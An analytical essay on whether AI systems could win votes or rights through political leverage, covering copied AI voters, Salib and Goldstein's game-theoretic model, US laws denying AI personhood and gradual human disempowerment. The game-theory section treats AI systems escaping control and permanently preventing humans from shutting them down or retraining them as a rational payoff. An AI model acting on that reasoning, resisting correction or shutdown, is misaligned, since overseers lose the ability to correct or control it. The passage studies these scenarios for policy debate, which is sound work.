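Anyone who represented animals would have to decide what the animals wanted. An AI system can answer that question for itself, at least in words, and it can carry out plans that help or harm people, so it may have kinds of leverage that animals lack. In the inequality for comparing cases, R + E + G + aB > C, only B, the newcomers' benefit, depends on whether anything can be good or bad for an AI system. Even a system that felt nothing could cast a vote or shut down a power grid, so the harm from revolt, R, and the electoral gain, E, depend on what the systems do.

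### Votes that anyone can copy

A chatbot can compare party manifestos and state a preference. If such systems had votes, parties would have a reason to campaign among them, and a party that expected their support would gain by giving them the vote. Party competition could therefore, in principle, extend the vote to AI systems, although it does nothing for animals.

The difficulty is how many AI systems there could be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss artificial minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Part of their argument, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, is that digital minds could come to outnumber humans because people can create them so much faster. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two claims: that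 one digital mind could benefit more from resources than any human, and that a great many digital minds could together outweigh humans. The difference matters in an election because, if each system had one vote, a million copies of a system with no needs would outvote a single system with enormous needs.

If Britain gave a vote to every running copy of an AI system, one company could run 5 million copies that all supported the same party. Alongside about 48 million human voters, the copies would make up 9.4 percent of the electorate. By the formula used for votes at sixteen, s(p_new − p_old), a party with 30 percent of the human vote would gain 6.6 points, and a rival with the same human support would lose 2.8. The company could then start another 5 million copies. At 48 million copies, AI systems would have half the votes, and each person's share of the vote would have halved, as each Swiss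 man's did in 1971. Even the party that gained would be taking a risk, since its opponents could get another company to do the same for them.

Parliament could instead give one vote to each system, however many copies were running. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) leaves open how to count AI systems in general, but suggests that identical copies that can coordinate would act as a single decision-maker. A company could get round the rule by training thousands of slightly different systems, so Parliament would probably have to fix the total number of AI votes, as it would for animals' proxies. A small fixed number would protect human voters but leave AI systems with little to offer a party.

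Copying would be less of a problem if AI systems decided for themselves how to vote. Before Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, landlords could find out how their tenants had voted and punish those who disobeyed. Secrecy would not protect an AI system as it protected tenants, because a developer can shape the system's preferences before it votes. Salib and Goldstein point out that, under current law, the owner of an AI system may instruct, modify or delete it at will. Giving such systems the vote would in effect give their owners extra votes, much like the second votes that Disraeli wanted for better-off householders in 1867.

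An AI system's vote would be its own only if the law stopped the owner from changing its political views. That would be hard to enforce, because a developer's choice of training material affects a system's views whether or not the developer intends it. The system would also need protection against being deleted or retrained as punishment for how it voted. It would need several other rights, then, before the vote was of any use to it.

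### Trading instead of fighting

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems without making any political demand. A threat can win concessions only if those who make it want something and can stop when they get it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider future AI systems that could meet both conditions. These systems would have roughly human abilities, and their goals would differ from their owners'. They would have some chance of escaping human control but could not be sure of winning a conflict.

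Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes switching the AIs off or retraining them to have different goals. An AI attack means anything that would permanently stop humans from doing either. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | AIs get | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |
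| Only the AIs attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only the humans attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

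Protecting AIs from the worst treatment, as cruelty laws protect animals, could keep the peace, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose a law against deletion meant that AIs that obeyed got 1,500, leaving humans with 3,500. The AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, and the humans would prefer using the AIs to leaving them alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, so the bargain would fail. The AIs also couldn't count on humans to keep the law, because humans would give up something every year to maintain the protection and could repeal it.

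Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack, but an ordinary court can enforce a contract for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

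This calculation leaves out impatience. Including it would not always just mean that more trades were needed, although Salib and Goldstein say it generally would. If there were one trade a year, and people valued next year's income at 0.9 times this year's, as in the example for 1832, all future trades together would be worth only 30, so peace would never be worth more than 5,000, however long it lasted. The two sides would need to gain more than 500 a year, which would take at least 167 trades. A busy economy could easily provide that many, but it would have to do so soon.

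Trade also does not remove the danger that each side attacks because it expects the other to. If humans are about to attack, the AIs still do better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights would help reduce this danger too, by showing that humans intend to trade.

### Why AI systems might not need the vote

Salib and Goldstein's objection to protective laws is the same commitment problem, with AIs in the place of the poor. While the vote lets the newcomers make later decisions themselves, Salib and Goldstein's solution, trade, leaves those decisions with the incumbents and gives them a reason to keep their word.

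Capable AI systems could be a permanent threat, like the German labour movement, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a permanent threat makes promises of payment believable. But the elite in that model cannot get rid of the poor, whereas humans might be able to delete an AI system and end the threat for good. If they expected the system to grow stronger, they would have a reason to delete it early.

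Salib and Goldstein make no firm recommendation about votes for AIs. They argue that if politics is mostly about dividing public money, votes would be one more costly gift that humans might take back. If politics also sets the rules for property, AIs without votes might lose their earnings to taxes. They note that foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote usually keep their property, because governments gain from doing business with them.

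Ansell and Samuels's account of the rising middle class is less reassuring, because AI systems that grew rich through trade would, like that middle class, have money that a government they did not control could take. Contract and property rights might then lead AI systems to demand votes, and they would have more money to press that demand.

Other proposals differ on which systems could benefit from such a bargain. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI system should own the computing power it needs and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. The paper includes systems far more capable than people, on the grounds that they would also want protection from one another. This reasoning holds only if several such systems exist and none can dominate the rest. Salib and Goldstein think that a system able to defeat humanity with little loss to itself would have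 little reason to trade, so giving it rights would make no difference.

Some experts fear that rights for AI systems would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already weigh conflicting human rights against each other and could do the same here. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI system, unlike a person, can go offline for a time without lasting harm. A system would still have something to gain from cooperating if people could pause it, but not if they could delete it at will.

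### Rights for the dangerous

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether an AI system is conscious or can suffer. They see this as an advantage because philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, while anyone can observe behaviour. They also doubt that people would give up much out of kindness, and cite factory farming as evidence.

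But this reason for granting rights would give a strong claim to a dangerous system that felt nothing and no claim to a harmless one that suffered. Salib and Goldstein reply that contract and property rights would also benefit any AI system with a welfare of its own, because it could decide what was good for it. Those rights would help only systems that can bargain and have something to sell. Britain's 1832 reform also left out the neediest people, the farm labourers.

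### American laws against AI personhood

If AI systems cannot threaten or vote, they have to depend on people's concern for them. American state legislators have so far shown little sign of such concern. According to the forum post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare that they are not conscious, or do something similar. Legal personhood is the ability to have legal rights and duties, which companies have as well as people.

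Four of these bills have become law. Idaho enacted the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in 2026, after its Senate voted 26 to 6 and its House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports.

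These margins do not show that legislators would ignore an AI system's suffering. Someone who compares AI to a hammer thinks it does not suffer, so for that person B is zero whatever the value of a. Supporters also had other reasons, including religious belief, child safety and a wish to stop companies from blaming their software for harm.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient by law and deny them personhood. *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing future*, published in News From The States, objects that whether machines can have feelings is a question of metaphysics. The bill was still in committee in March 2026.

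Laws in Idaho and Utah prevent any government body, including the courts, from recognising an AI system as a legal person. A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates their effect when it warns that they close the question permanently. Their more immediate effect is on the courts, which secured the vote for Ezekiel Gillespie in Wisconsin and for the women of Appenzell after voters had refused it.

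Almost nobody organised against the bills, another sign of how little support AI systems have. The disability reforms in Spain and Germany depended on relatives and charities that kept up pressure for years. The companies that build AI systems are poorly placed to play that role. The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic, one of the largest, calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". But a developer that supported property rights for its systems would be giving up its most valuable asset.

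AI systems may still find allies among existing voters. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a bloc of workers and entrepreneurs whose livelihoods depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost their jobs to it. Such a bloc could influence politicians on behalf of AI systems, as American farmers' organisations did on behalf of women. But its members would want AI to be widely used, and could easily want that without wanting it to have rights.

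### When governments no longer need people

If AI systems could do most of what people do, they might gain leverage, but people would lose some of theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Drawing on Charles Tilly, the paper attributes the growth of public education and political rights partly to these needs. If machines did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies' profits and would have less reason to listen to anyone else. The closest existing examples are states funded by oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of their elites and armies without taxing most of their citizens.

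Governments also need people to keep them in power. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who mistreats their families risks a coup. Automated forces might never refuse, and automated surveillance might find the organisers of a protest before it begins.

In the numerical example for 1832, a revolt that is certain to succeed is worth 16 to a poor person, and elite rule without transfers is worth 10. If a failed revolt left the poor with nothing, they would revolt only if their chance of success was better than 10 in 16, or 62.5 percent. An elite whose automated police kept the chance below that level would not need to offer the poor money or votes.

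Most people in democracies already have the vote, so to reduce their power a government would have to take it away or make it matter less. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while politicians came to rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. Voters would then find it harder to understand or change decisions. Paying everyone an income from the profits of AI would prevent poverty, but it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them.

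Jedlička replies that this scenario leaves out resistance. People organise when a technology threatens their livelihoods, as the Luddites did in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did in their 2023 strike. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, for example, has stronger protection for workers than the United States.

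This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose power everywhere without a fight, but a weaker reason to think they would win. Jedlička's examples include the Swing riots, which won the rioters neither a vote nor better poor relief. Later protesters might also face the automated forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Resistance therefore has the best chance while governments still rely on human workers and soldiers.

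The history of the franchise also casts doubt on how much these needs mattered. The comparisons across countries only weakly support the idea that men won the vote by fighting, and many countries gave women the vote without requiring them to fight. Southern landowners depended on Black workers when their states took the vote away from Black men, so being needed for work does not guarantee political rights. Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969 and remained one afterwards, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers.

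People with severe intellectual disabilities have recently regained the vote, although no government needs their labour. But the electorates that restored it were mostly people with jobs, money and the ability to organise, who had little to lose by doing so. If most voters lost their economic importance at once, they would have no stronger group to protect them. The owners of AI systems would be the obvious candidates for that role, but they would pay for most of what the other voters asked for.

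People may also remain economically important for longer than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is still better off paying an accountant $300, because she would lose $500 in fees by doing them herself. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computer chips for more valuable work.

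This depends on what AI systems are short of. People need energy to live, but not advanced chips. If energy were the scarce resource, AI systems or their owners would have a reason to take it from people instead of hiring them. Even where jobs survived, they would give workers political leverage only if employers could not easily replace one worker with another.
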